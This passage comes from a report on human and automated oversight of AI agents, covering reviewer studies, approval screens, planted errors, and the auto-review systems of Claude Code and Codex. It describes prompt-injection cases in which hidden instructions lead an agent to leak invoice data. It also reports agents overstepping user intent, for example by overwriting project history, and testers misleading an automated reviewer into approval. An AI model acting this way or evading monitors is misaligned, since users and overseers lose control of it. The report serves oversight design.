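The smaller studies give imprecise estimates even for the conditions they tested. In the third browsing study, 13 of 24 answers were correct, which is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 72% if the answers were independent. Several answers came from the same person, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

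A company can't correct for all this by picking the study most like its own work. A clerk who approves changes to suppliers' bank details knows the suppliers, may be able to call them, and could lose the company a lot of money by getting one wrong, all of which should help. But the same clerk may see a forgery once a year, after hundreds of genuine changes, and the forger will have tried to make it look normal. None of the experiments combined these conditions.

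If five forged changes arrived in a year, the company would expect two to get through if the clerk caught 60% of them, and four or five if the clerk caught 13.6%. A clerk might also catch nearly every payment with an extra zero but almost no forged letters, so even a rate measured in the company's own accounts department would need to be broken down by type of error before anyone relied on it.

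## What helps reviewers catch more?

Showing reviewers the facts they need to judge an action is the remedy best supported by studies of AI agents. Forcing people to pause and think has had mixed results. Researchers have tested planted errors, second reviewers and training mostly in other fields. Reviewers miss some errors because the screen doesn't show them and others because their attention has faded (see "Why do people stop checking automation that usually works?"), so a company will probably need more than one remedy.

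### What the reviewer sees

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy individual invoice lines into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless. The request doesn't show that the file contains data the user wanted to keep inside the company.

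*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* uses this example and tests how much of the history a reviewer needs. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens. The first, a plain prompt, briefly described the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call, and the third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of the agent's steps.

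The fourth screen showed the same facts as the third but organised them by consequence. Just above the buttons, reviewers could read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. They could also open the log entries behind this statement.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
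| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The gain from organising them is uncertain because only 20 people used each screen. After allowing for differences between people and tasks, the researchers estimated that the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range is from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on both screens.

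With the last screen, reviewers also approved 7 fewer of 120 sound requests than with the plain prompt. That difference could be chance, but it would matter in a job where nearly all requests are sound. If 10 of 1,000 requests were bad and reviewers performed as they did in the study, replacing the plain prompt with the last screen would catch about 3 more bad requests and block about 58 more sound ones. Reading time would rise from about four and a half hours to about nine. The change is worthwhile for reviewing changes to bank details but not for €40 refunds.

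The accuracy of a statement about consequences depends on the software that produces it. In a separate test, the program that traced where files came from raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and could not decide on 6. The researchers have not yet tested whether reviewers notice when the statement on their screen is wrong.

### Summaries that make people too sure

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a helpful summary can also raise false confidence. In their second study, people judged a browsing agent's finished work with one of three aids. They recognised 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each aid was used on different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. Participants valued the list of assumptions, which might reveal,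 for example, that the agent had priced a museum membership without guests.

The third study combined the checklist with the agent's full log. People who recognised a wrong result took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 on the ordinary screen, but overall accuracy barely changed (77% against 73%). Participants who missed an error were more confident in their answer than those who missed one on the ordinary screen (4.8 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale). With 12 participants, the time saved could easily be due to chance. The evidence for the rise in false confidence is slightly stronger.

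The researchers suspect green check marks contributed. The checklist marked a requirement green whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if it hadn't. An accounts department could avoid this by having software tick "account matches the supplier register" only after comparing the two numbers itself.

People who oversee an agent that works through the screen must also follow its clicks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, participants saw the agent's written plan beside a recording of its actions. Eight of the 22 said they often missed actions while switching between the two. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less attention for the website.

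The same participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it. The study therefore recommends confirmations that list what the agent inspected, which options it considered and which manipulative elements it noticed. Nobody has tested confirmations of this kind. The list would help a reviewer understand the agent's choice, but a list written by the agent would be weak evidence that the choice was right.

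Review tools should make an agent's work quicker to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. For someone approving an invoice, a link to the matching line of the purchase order should therefore be more useful than a paragraph about why the invoice matches.

### Forced pauses

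Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this, using an AI adviser rather than an agent. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

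When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if they had a forced pause. The pauses raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but this only partly offset the harm from the wrong advice, since people with no AI picked the right one 49% of the time.

Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the pauses did not measurably change accuracy. They also made the system seem more complex. The benefit was clear among people who enjoy demanding thinking, but among the others it was small enough that it could have been due to chance. This is a problem for employers, because the people most likely to approve without checking may gain the least.

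Other studies are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* mentions a 373-person experiment on psychiatric judgements of violence risk, in which three kinds of forced thinking failed to reduce the influence of AI advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions about an AI's plan, which is closer to supervising an agent. Its 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error.

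One group of participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth answered no questions. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions worked best. People who answered them judged more accurately than those who answered the what-if questions, but not significantly more accurately than those who answered none. The assumptions group came last in an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so their preferences are a poor guide to which questions work.

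The evidence is too weak to justify a compulsory question at every approval. For a few costly actions, it would be reasonable to have the reviewer commit to an answer before seeing the agent's. For example, a clerk could phone the supplier and type in the account number before seeing the one the agent proposes. The software can then compare the two, so the safeguard doesn't depend entirely on the clerk's attention.

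Writing one's own test works in a similar way, because the reviewer has to decide what the right result would be. In the Python study by Dissanayake and colleagues, nearly all repairs of silent faults followed a test aimed at the fault. But participants chose their own checks, and better programmers may write better tests. An experiment that required some people to write a test before seeing the agent's code would show whether writing the test itself helps.

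### Planting errors

Airports show screeners fake threats because real ones are so rare that they are easy to miss. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that adds pictures of weapons and bombs to X-ray images of real bags. Screeners see threats more often and learn whether they caught them, and their employer can measure their performance. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls too low must attend further training.

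*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* shows that planted targets can improve detection of real ones. In its first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 real images. The researchers then added 50 planted images, with a T in half of them for some students and in all of them for the others. After each planted image, they told the students whether it had contained a T. With these additions, the students found more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed at about 2% or less.

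Planted targets had to resemble the real ones to help. When students looked for both T and O, they improved more on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. So planting invoices with wrong totals may do little to help a clerk notice a forged letter about a new bank account.

Another experiment suggested that planted targets help mainly by making targets seem more common, rather than by giving feedback. Planting one error a month might be enough to measure a team's performance over several years, but it is unlikely to keep anyone alert. The students saw one planted image for every five real ones, and nobody has established how few would keep reviewers alert at work.

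Researchers have planted errors to measure how well people review AI agents, but they haven't shown that this improves reviewers' later work. Anthropic planted only one dangerous command per person in its test. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that no AI company has published a comparable test of the employees who review what its automated monitors flag.

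Planted errors can also make checking worth an employee's effort, and Yin and colleagues proposed them to address the incentive problem. In the earlier example, a clerk who valued the effort of a check at €2 needed a reward of €20,000 per catch if the agent made one error in 10,000 actions. If the company plants an error in one of every 50 actions, the reward only needs to be about €100. A clerk who checks 50 actions a day would earn it about once a day, and the company would already know the catch was genuine because it had planted the error.

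A planted error must do no harm if a reviewer approves it, as in Anthropic's test. An accounts department would need software that discards a planted payment even if the clerk approves it, and that reveals the test before anyone phones a real supplier about the payment.

### Limiting the load

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, proposes limiting how many reviews each person handles at each level of risk. When requests exceed the limit, the company slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. Without such a rule, reviewers have to read faster to keep up.

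The company should decide this in advance because the number of flags can surge suddenly. Anthropic's staff read about 50 flagged records of agents' work a week. Pistillo and colleagues point out that if an incident produced 5,000 flags, clearing them at that pace would take about 100 weeks. Staff could read faster in an emergency, but they might then miss more.

Nobody has tested such limits with people who supervise agents. Turan's simulation supports them, but only because it assumes that reviewers tire. The low catch rate among Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts also suggests that limits would help. Having agents ask fewer questions, as discussed in "When should an agent stop and ask, and whom?", reduces the load without adding staff.

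Rotation, breaks and shifts are also only proposals for agent supervision. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI, and suggest that reviewers could be given a break when they miss a planted error. A company should rotate reviewers within a group that knows the work, because a rested reviewer who has never dealt with a supplier may miss a problem that a tired colleague would recognise.

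### A second reviewer

Adding a second person has had mixed results in studies of people searching images for rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites one study in which two searchers missed fewer rare targets and another in which they did not. In Skitka's flight experiments, pairs did no better than individuals. For AI agents, a second human review is still only a proposal.

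If a company pays for a second review, it should hide the first reviewer's answer until the second has decided. Otherwise, the second reviewer can rely on the first, just as the first relied on the agent. Mitchell and colleagues also want reviewers who gain nothing from an approval, which would rule out a salesperson whose bonus depends on the contract under review. The section "Who answers for an agent's mistakes?" covers naming one person who remains accountable.

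### Practice and training

Mitchell et al. and Reid et al. both propose that people keep doing some of the work without the agent. Nobody has tested how much practice supervisors of agents need. Practice also produces answers that don't depend on the agent. If clerks match 100 of each month's 2,000 invoices themselves and the agent matches the same 100 separately, every disagreement means that the clerks or the agent made a mistake. A clerk who only reviews the agent's matches might never find it.

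Some evidence, mostly from other fields, supports training. Flight crews who learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many unannounced events. In the Python study, participants fixed more silent faults after seeing how their first solutions turned out, though practice may explain part of this. Both results support training with real examples and feedback over general advice to be careful.

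Mitchell and colleagues also suggest teaching people to notice when their attention fades. That may be difficult, because some of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed about everyday AI use noticed a lapse only after something went wrong. One said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". Another said that when they were busy, "I might not even realize" it was happening.

### What to measure

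Zhu and Cai argue that organisations should judge oversight by what people detect, how well they intervene, how long this takes, how demanding it is and whether the damage gets repaired. The mere presence of an approval button reveals none of this. A company could start with these measures:

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors caught | Which known errors get past reviewers | Reviewers may recognise tests, and real errors may look different |
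| Share of sound requests refused | Whether caution is holding up good work | Someone has to establish later which requests were sound |
| Time per decision | Whether people have stopped reading | Experienced reviewers may be faster for good reasons |
| Requests per reviewer and age of the queue | Whether people have enough time | A short queue may mean that people approve everything |
| Time from action to repair | Whether a catch comes early enough to help | An average can hide a few dangerous delays |

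The last measure should run until someone has fixed the problem. In an incident at OpenAI that Pistillo and colleagues describe, monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. A measure that stopped when the review began would have shown a very fast response because it would have left out those two and a half hours.

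Reid and colleagues suggest measuring reviewers' errors with past requests, including some that nearly caused harm, rather than with invented errors. The company has people judge these requests with plenty of time and information, then compares their judgements with what reviewers decide about the same requests under their normal workload. If the careful judgements are right, this can reveal false refusals as well as missed errors.

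A handful of tests isn't enough to rank individual employees. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. With 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. Most companies would have to combine results across a team, while still keeping separate results for different types of error, such as forged bank details and wrong totals.

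The approval rate is a poor substitute because it doesn't separate correct refusals from mistaken ones. In the earlier example with 10 bad requests in 1,000, switching from the plain prompt to the last screen would lower the approval rate from about 91% to 85%. About 58 of the 61 extra refusals would be of sound requests, so a manager who looked only at the approval rate might overestimate how many more bad requests the new screen catches.

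Reviewers' confidence is no better as a measure on its own. Most participants who missed a silent fault in the Python study were confident in their work, and the checklist for the browsing agent made people surer of their wrong answers. In the four-screen experiment, confidence matched accuracy better on the fuller screens. But the researchers could see this only because they knew the right answers, and a company that knows the right answers can measure accuracy directly.

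Any of these measures can also change the behaviour it is meant to track. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. If a company rewards long reading times, clerks can leave requests open while they do something else. If it rewards refusals, they can block sound payments. Paying clerks to catch planted errors carries the same risk unless they are also penalised for blocking sound payments.

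## Can automated review replace approval prompts?

For routine work by coding agents, an automated reviewer can probably replace most approval prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while paid testers refused 13.6% of them. But most of the evidence comes from companies that sell these reviewers, and it concerns programming rather than payments or customer service. Even Anthropic advises people to review the most serious changes themselves.

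### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. Anthropic describes a fixed order of checks for each tool call:

1. The software applies any rules that the user or company has written. A "deny" rule blocks the call, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, and an "allow" rule lets the call run.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder, with a few exceptions.
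3. A second AI model, called the classifier, judges almost everything else, mainly shell commands and requests to outside systems.
4. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason. It can then look for a safer route or ask the user.

Auto mode ignores the broadest allow rules, such as one that allows any command run through Python, because those rules would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

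After three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user for approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. If no user is present, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

The classifier works in two stages. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, a quick first check gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a tool call, the model reasons through it before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and both stages together blocked 0.4%.

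The second stage also lets a larger share of dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The first stage alone missed 6.6%, and the full system missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since moved to a newer classifier model, so the current rate may differ.

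In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not intend it to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a clerk who tells the invoice agent to "sort out this supplier's account" may not want it to change the bank details.

The classifier reads the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic leaves these out so that neither the agent nor text on a malicious web page can persuade the classifier to approve an action. If the invoice agent worked this way, a forged letter might fool the agent, but the classifier would see only the agent's attempt to change an account number that the clerk had not mentioned. A separate program scans incoming content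 for hidden instructions and warns the agent about them.

### Actions it never approves

Anthropic's auto mode blocks some actions whatever the user has said in the conversation, including sending code or passwords to an outside destination. To send them, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Companies can add their own absolute prohibitions.

Auto mode also won't approve a command that it recognises as deleting the user's home folder or the whole file system. In a terminal, it prompts the user and rejects the command if nobody responds within two minutes. This check covers two common deletion commands and can miss some forms of them, so it doesn't replace limits enforced by the operating system.

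Many other actions are blocked unless the user specifically asks for them, including releases to live systems, mass deletion of cloud storage and changes to access rights. Anthropic says that "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise overwriting a project's history, but an instruction naming that exact action does. Such an approval normally covers only one action.

### OpenAI's version

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts with a sandbox, which limits the files and websites that the agent's commands can reach. Its automated reviewer, Auto-review, judges only requests to go beyond those limits. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

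| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox would have interrupted someone, instead of 3.

On artificial test cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent had gone too far. It refused 99.3% of actions in which hidden instructions led the agent to run an attacker's code or send data out. When the researchers included other effects of hidden instructions, such as deletions, that rate fell to 90.2%, though they considered most of the additional misses not serious enough to block.

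OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer also reads the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls. This gives the reviewer more context than Anthropic's classifier has, but also exposes it to more text that could mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews of the same turn.

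### How it became the default

Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code's auto mode to Team plan customers in March, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it available to all users in July. Auto mode became the default for Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. Enterprise customers still had to turn it on.

That changed on September 28. According to Anthropic's change log, new interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan, including Enterprise, unless someone has chosen another setting. Sessions still start with manual approval at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and at companies on older versions of the software. Administrators can turn auto mode off.

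Enterprise customers get a different default in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Most of their new tasks still start in "Manually approve", except those in the Chrome side panel. A programmer and an accountant at the same company may therefore have opposite defaults.

OpenAI has been more cautious with its default. As of May 2026, Codex still sent approval requests to the user unless someone switched on Auto-review.

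### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, including only those from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it.

Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, as deleting rows from a live database would. The gap remained at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

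These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each caused serious harm. If the software flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate would be 6.3%. If it flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, including the 63 harmful ones, the rate would be 2.4%. The two modes would be equally safe, but auto mode would look much safer because it had more false alarms. Auto mode could cause more false alarms because sessions that run longer without interruption give the software more to flag. If auto mode sessions were flagged less often, the comparison would understate auto mode's advantage.

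Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode was not yet the default. Anthropic had warned against relying on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure. If users followed that advice, the manual group did more of the work that could cause serious harm.

A model graded the sessions, and it could make the same mistake about consent as the classifier and classify "clean up the PR" as an explicit request to overwrite the history. The session would then not count as unintended harm, and auto mode would look better than it was. Anthropic doesn't report how well the grades matched people's judgements, or how many sessions it graded.

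This evidence is still useful because it comes from real work, and it supports the same conclusion as the experiment with testers. A stronger study would randomly assign each user to one mode, measure the share of all sessions that were harmful, and have people check a sample of the grades.

### The case for replacing prompts

An automated reviewer pays the same attention to the five-hundredth command as to the first, unlike the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

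Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the old default. Anthropic adds that auto mode users at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes, though enthusiastic users may have submitted more anyway.

Fewer interruptions can improve safety too, since many users respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. Anthropic says it designed auto mode mainly for these users. A reviewer that misses 17% of overreaching actions is a large improvement over no checks at all, but Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully.

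### Objections and replies

**The reviewer may share the agent's mistakes.** Claude Code's classifier and agent are usually both Claude models, so they may make the same wrong assumption, such as mistaking a live database for a test copy because of its name. Anthropic responds to this risk by withholding the agent's arguments from the classifier. Trębacz and colleagues note that an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval as an obstacle, while a separate reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. These measures make it harder for the agent to persuade the reviewer, but they don't give the reviewer different knowledge. A model from another company might help as the reviewer, though nobody has shown how much.

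**The reviewer lacks business context.** It may have no record that a customer is in a lawsuit or that a supplier changed owners last week. Companies can describe their systems and rules to it, but this helps only if someone thinks to include the relevant fact. A hurried employee may not know it either, but a clerk who has worked with the supplier for years might, which is a good reason to keep a person involved.

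**Auto mode's review checks for dangerous actions, not bad work.** Auto mode lets the agent edit files in its working folder without review, so faulty code gets through. It also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, so Claude can go further in the wrong direction after misunderstanding a task. Approving a plan at the start and reviewing the result at the end therefore still matter.

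**Most of the evidence comes from the sellers.** Anthropic and OpenAI ran most of the tests, and Anthropic chose the customers Vorwerck interviewed. However, both companies published unflattering results, including the 17% miss rate, and OpenAI has published its reviewer's code and default policy. Outside testers also attacked auto mode, which still missed 7% of their attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it. A company can gather its own evidence by planting errors and checking whether the reviewer catches them.

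When automated review replaces an approval prompt, no person has understood the action before it runs. A prompt at least gives someone the chance to understand it. Supporters of automated review can rightly reply that people approve many prompts by reflex, without understanding the action. But some companies have written procedures that require a named person to approve each change, or auditors who expect it. If the default switches to automated review, these companies have to rewrite the procedure or turn manual approval back on.

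Anthropic accepts part of this argument. When it announced the new default, it still recommended "reviewing Claude's actions yourself" for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Some customers already keep human review for certain tasks. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out.

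### What employees still do

Writing rules becomes a larger part of the job. Users describe trusted systems and prohibited actions to auto mode in ordinary sentences, which is simple but error-prone. For example, a user who replaces the built-in list of absolute prohibitions and leaves out the entry that keeps the defaults removes the rule against sending data outside.

Companies also need to know which rules employees can override. In auto mode, a developer's personal exception can override a company's ordinary prohibition. It can't override a deny rule in the settings that administrators control, because that rule applies before the classifier runs. The classifier also enforces instructions that users give in conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've checked", but these can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation.

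Deciding blocked cases takes less time but more thought. Claude Code lists recent blocks, and the user can let the agent retry one. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the action again and may still block it. Repeated blocks often mean that the reviewer lacks information about a legitimate system, so the employee should find the cause before adding an exception. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block, which suggests a manageable number of cases.

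Before auto mode existed, the Nuro engineer built a system in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person on Slack. This leaves people more to decide than auto mode does, but it may suit an accounts department better because a person sees doubtful payments before the agent looks for another route.

**Log samples** have to include approved actions, because these include the harmful ones the automated reviewer missed. Random samples find few of them. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer misses 17% of those, about one approved action in 5,900 is harmful. An employee who reads 200 at random has about a 3% chance of finding one. It makes more sense to check mainly deletions, messages to outsiders and permission changes, with a smaller random sample to catch unexpected problems.

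**Handling incidents** also remains with people. When a harmful action gets past the automated reviewer, someone has to stop the agent, withdraw its credentials, repair the damage and tell those affected. They should also check whether the reviewer approved similar actions elsewhere, because a mistake in its rules can affect every employee who uses them.

### Sandboxes, narrow credentials and undo

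Some safeguards work without anyone, human or AI, judging each action:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Access to files and websites outside set limits | Damage to anything inside the limits |
| Narrow credentials | Operations the agent has no permission for | Misuse of permissions the task requires |
| Undo | Permanent loss of changed or deleted data | Sent messages, completed payments, exposed passwords |

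A sandbox can remove most of the need for review, as in OpenAI's example, where 9,280 actions went unreviewed. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default Codex runs with network access off and the operating system enforces the limits on files. A misleading web page therefore can't lift those limits.

Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation. OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox's limits if too many harmless actions need review, before configuring the automated reviewer to approve them. For its own staff, OpenAI combines Auto-review with a compulsory sandbox and a list of permitted websites.

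These safeguards cover much of the invoice agent's work. A sandbox can confine it to the invoice folder, its credentials can let it draft payments but not send them, and clerks can undo a wrong booking. The safeguards are less help with changes to a supplier's bank details, because an agent assigned to make those changes needs permission to do so, and the company can't count on recovering the payments that follow. An automated reviewer could notice that the clerk never asked for the change, but it couldn't tell whether the supplier had really moved its account, which a clerk can check by calling the supplier.

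## Who answers for an agent's mistakes?

How responsible a manager feels for an agent's work may depend on what the company calls the agent. Some companies now give agents names, job titles and places on organisation charts, and there is some evidence that this makes managers check the agents' work less carefully.

### When the agent is called an employee

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) imagine an accounts payable agent called Heath Ledger. It has a job description and monthly performance reviews, and it prepares invoices for payment but cannot release money without a manager's sign-off. The researchers, from Boston University and Boston Consulting Group, surveyed 1,261 managers in HR and finance, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on organisation or workflow charts.

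The researchers then gave managers five documents with planted errors and 20 minutes to review them. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. The researchers told some managers that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool, others that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest that the author was Alex, a human employee who reported to them. The researchers received 813 usable responses.

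On average, labeling the author an AI employee rather than an AI tool made no significant difference. But in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Dunham (2026) reports from the version published on July 1 that the "employee" label lowered error detection by about 16% among managers whose companies already listed agents on their organization charts.

A draft from March shows that the 16% fall is in a score that combines how many errors people found with how many of their corrections were right. These managers found about 37% of the errors in the AI tool's work and 30% of those in the AI employee's.

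Managers who thought they were checking an AI employee also asked for someone else's review more often, in 72% of cases instead of 50%. Wiles told Dunham that managers were "kicking it down the road", which may be too harsh. The experiment paid managers for requesting a review when they had missed more than half the errors and penalised them for requesting one when they had caught most of them. By that standard, the managers who thought they were checking an AI employee made better decisions about when to ask for help. At work, though, a second review takes up a colleague's time.

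The label also affected whom the managers held responsible. When they divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents, they gave themselves about 42 points instead of 51, and the AI system about 27 instead of 19. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass describes a company whose agent is called Kevin, where people respond to errors by asking why Kevin made a mistake. Managers can't penalize an agent by withholding a bonus, so any responsibility they assign to it has no consequences for anyone.

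### How far to trust the result

A subgroup result needs extra caution when a study finds no average effect, because researchers who check enough subgroups will eventually find a difference by chance. If 23% of the people in the experiment worked at companies with agents on their charts, only about 60 people from those companies saw each label. The label's effect on the review score differed by 8.4 percentage points between companies with and without agents on their charts, but the difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 16 points, and the evidence for the shift in responsibility is even weaker.

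Some features of the study make it less likely that the result is a fluke. The researchers registered their outcomes in advance and asked about organisation charts roughly a week before the experiment, so the label could not have influenced the answers. They also split the managers by industry, company size and use of AI, and none of these splits produced the same pattern.

The cause of the effect is less clear. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but they did not randomise which companies had agents on their organisation charts. Companies that did were larger and about twice as likely to describe AI as a teammate, so taking the agent off the chart might change nothing.

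Besides the word "employee", the descriptions differed in how long managers had worked with the AI. They had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. Some managers may have checked ALEX-3 less because it seemed to have a longer track record.

I don't expect every company to see a 16% drop, but describing an agent as software and putting a person's name next to it is an easy precaution.

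### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame, even if that person had little control. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which many people blamed the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. In another case, the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot switched off when the plane's speed sensors iced over. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised for.

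The person supervising an automated system is sometimes partly at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention, but it also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention when they monitor a system that usually works. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

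It is fair to hold a supervisor responsible for an agent's mistake if the supervisor had the authority to stop it, enough time to check and the information needed to recognise it. Suppose a clerk has to approve 200 changes to suppliers' bank details a day. Calling a supplier to confirm one takes ten minutes, so confirming them all would take 33 hours. If a forged change gets through, the manager who set that workload is more responsible than the clerk. But a clerk who had only ten changes to check and skipped the call should answer for it.

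It also helps to ask what others would have done in the same position. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a dangerous command. When so many people make the same mistake, punishing one of them is unlikely to prevent it from happening again.

There is still a case for holding supervisors responsible. Wiles and colleagues cite research showing that people scrutinise their work more carefully when they expect someone to evaluate their judgement. Their own experiment suggests how a supervisor could end up in Elish's crumple zone. A manager may feel that the AI employee is responsible while approving its work, then find after an accident that the log contains only the manager's name.

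### What the law requires

A company usually has to answer to outsiders for its agent's mistakes. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Some laws go further and require a person to oversee certain systems or take part in certain decisions. The main rules in December 2026 are:

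| Rule | Whom it binds | What it covers | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Companies that supply or use high-risk AI systems | Listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products | Understand the system's limits, notice faults, override its output and stop it |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that process personal data under EU law | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on someone | Judge the case and change the result |
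| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Organisations that process personal data under UK law | The same kind of decision | Play a meaningful part in the decision, or review it if the affected person asks |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Any agent an organisation deploys | Approve or refuse actions at important checkpoints |
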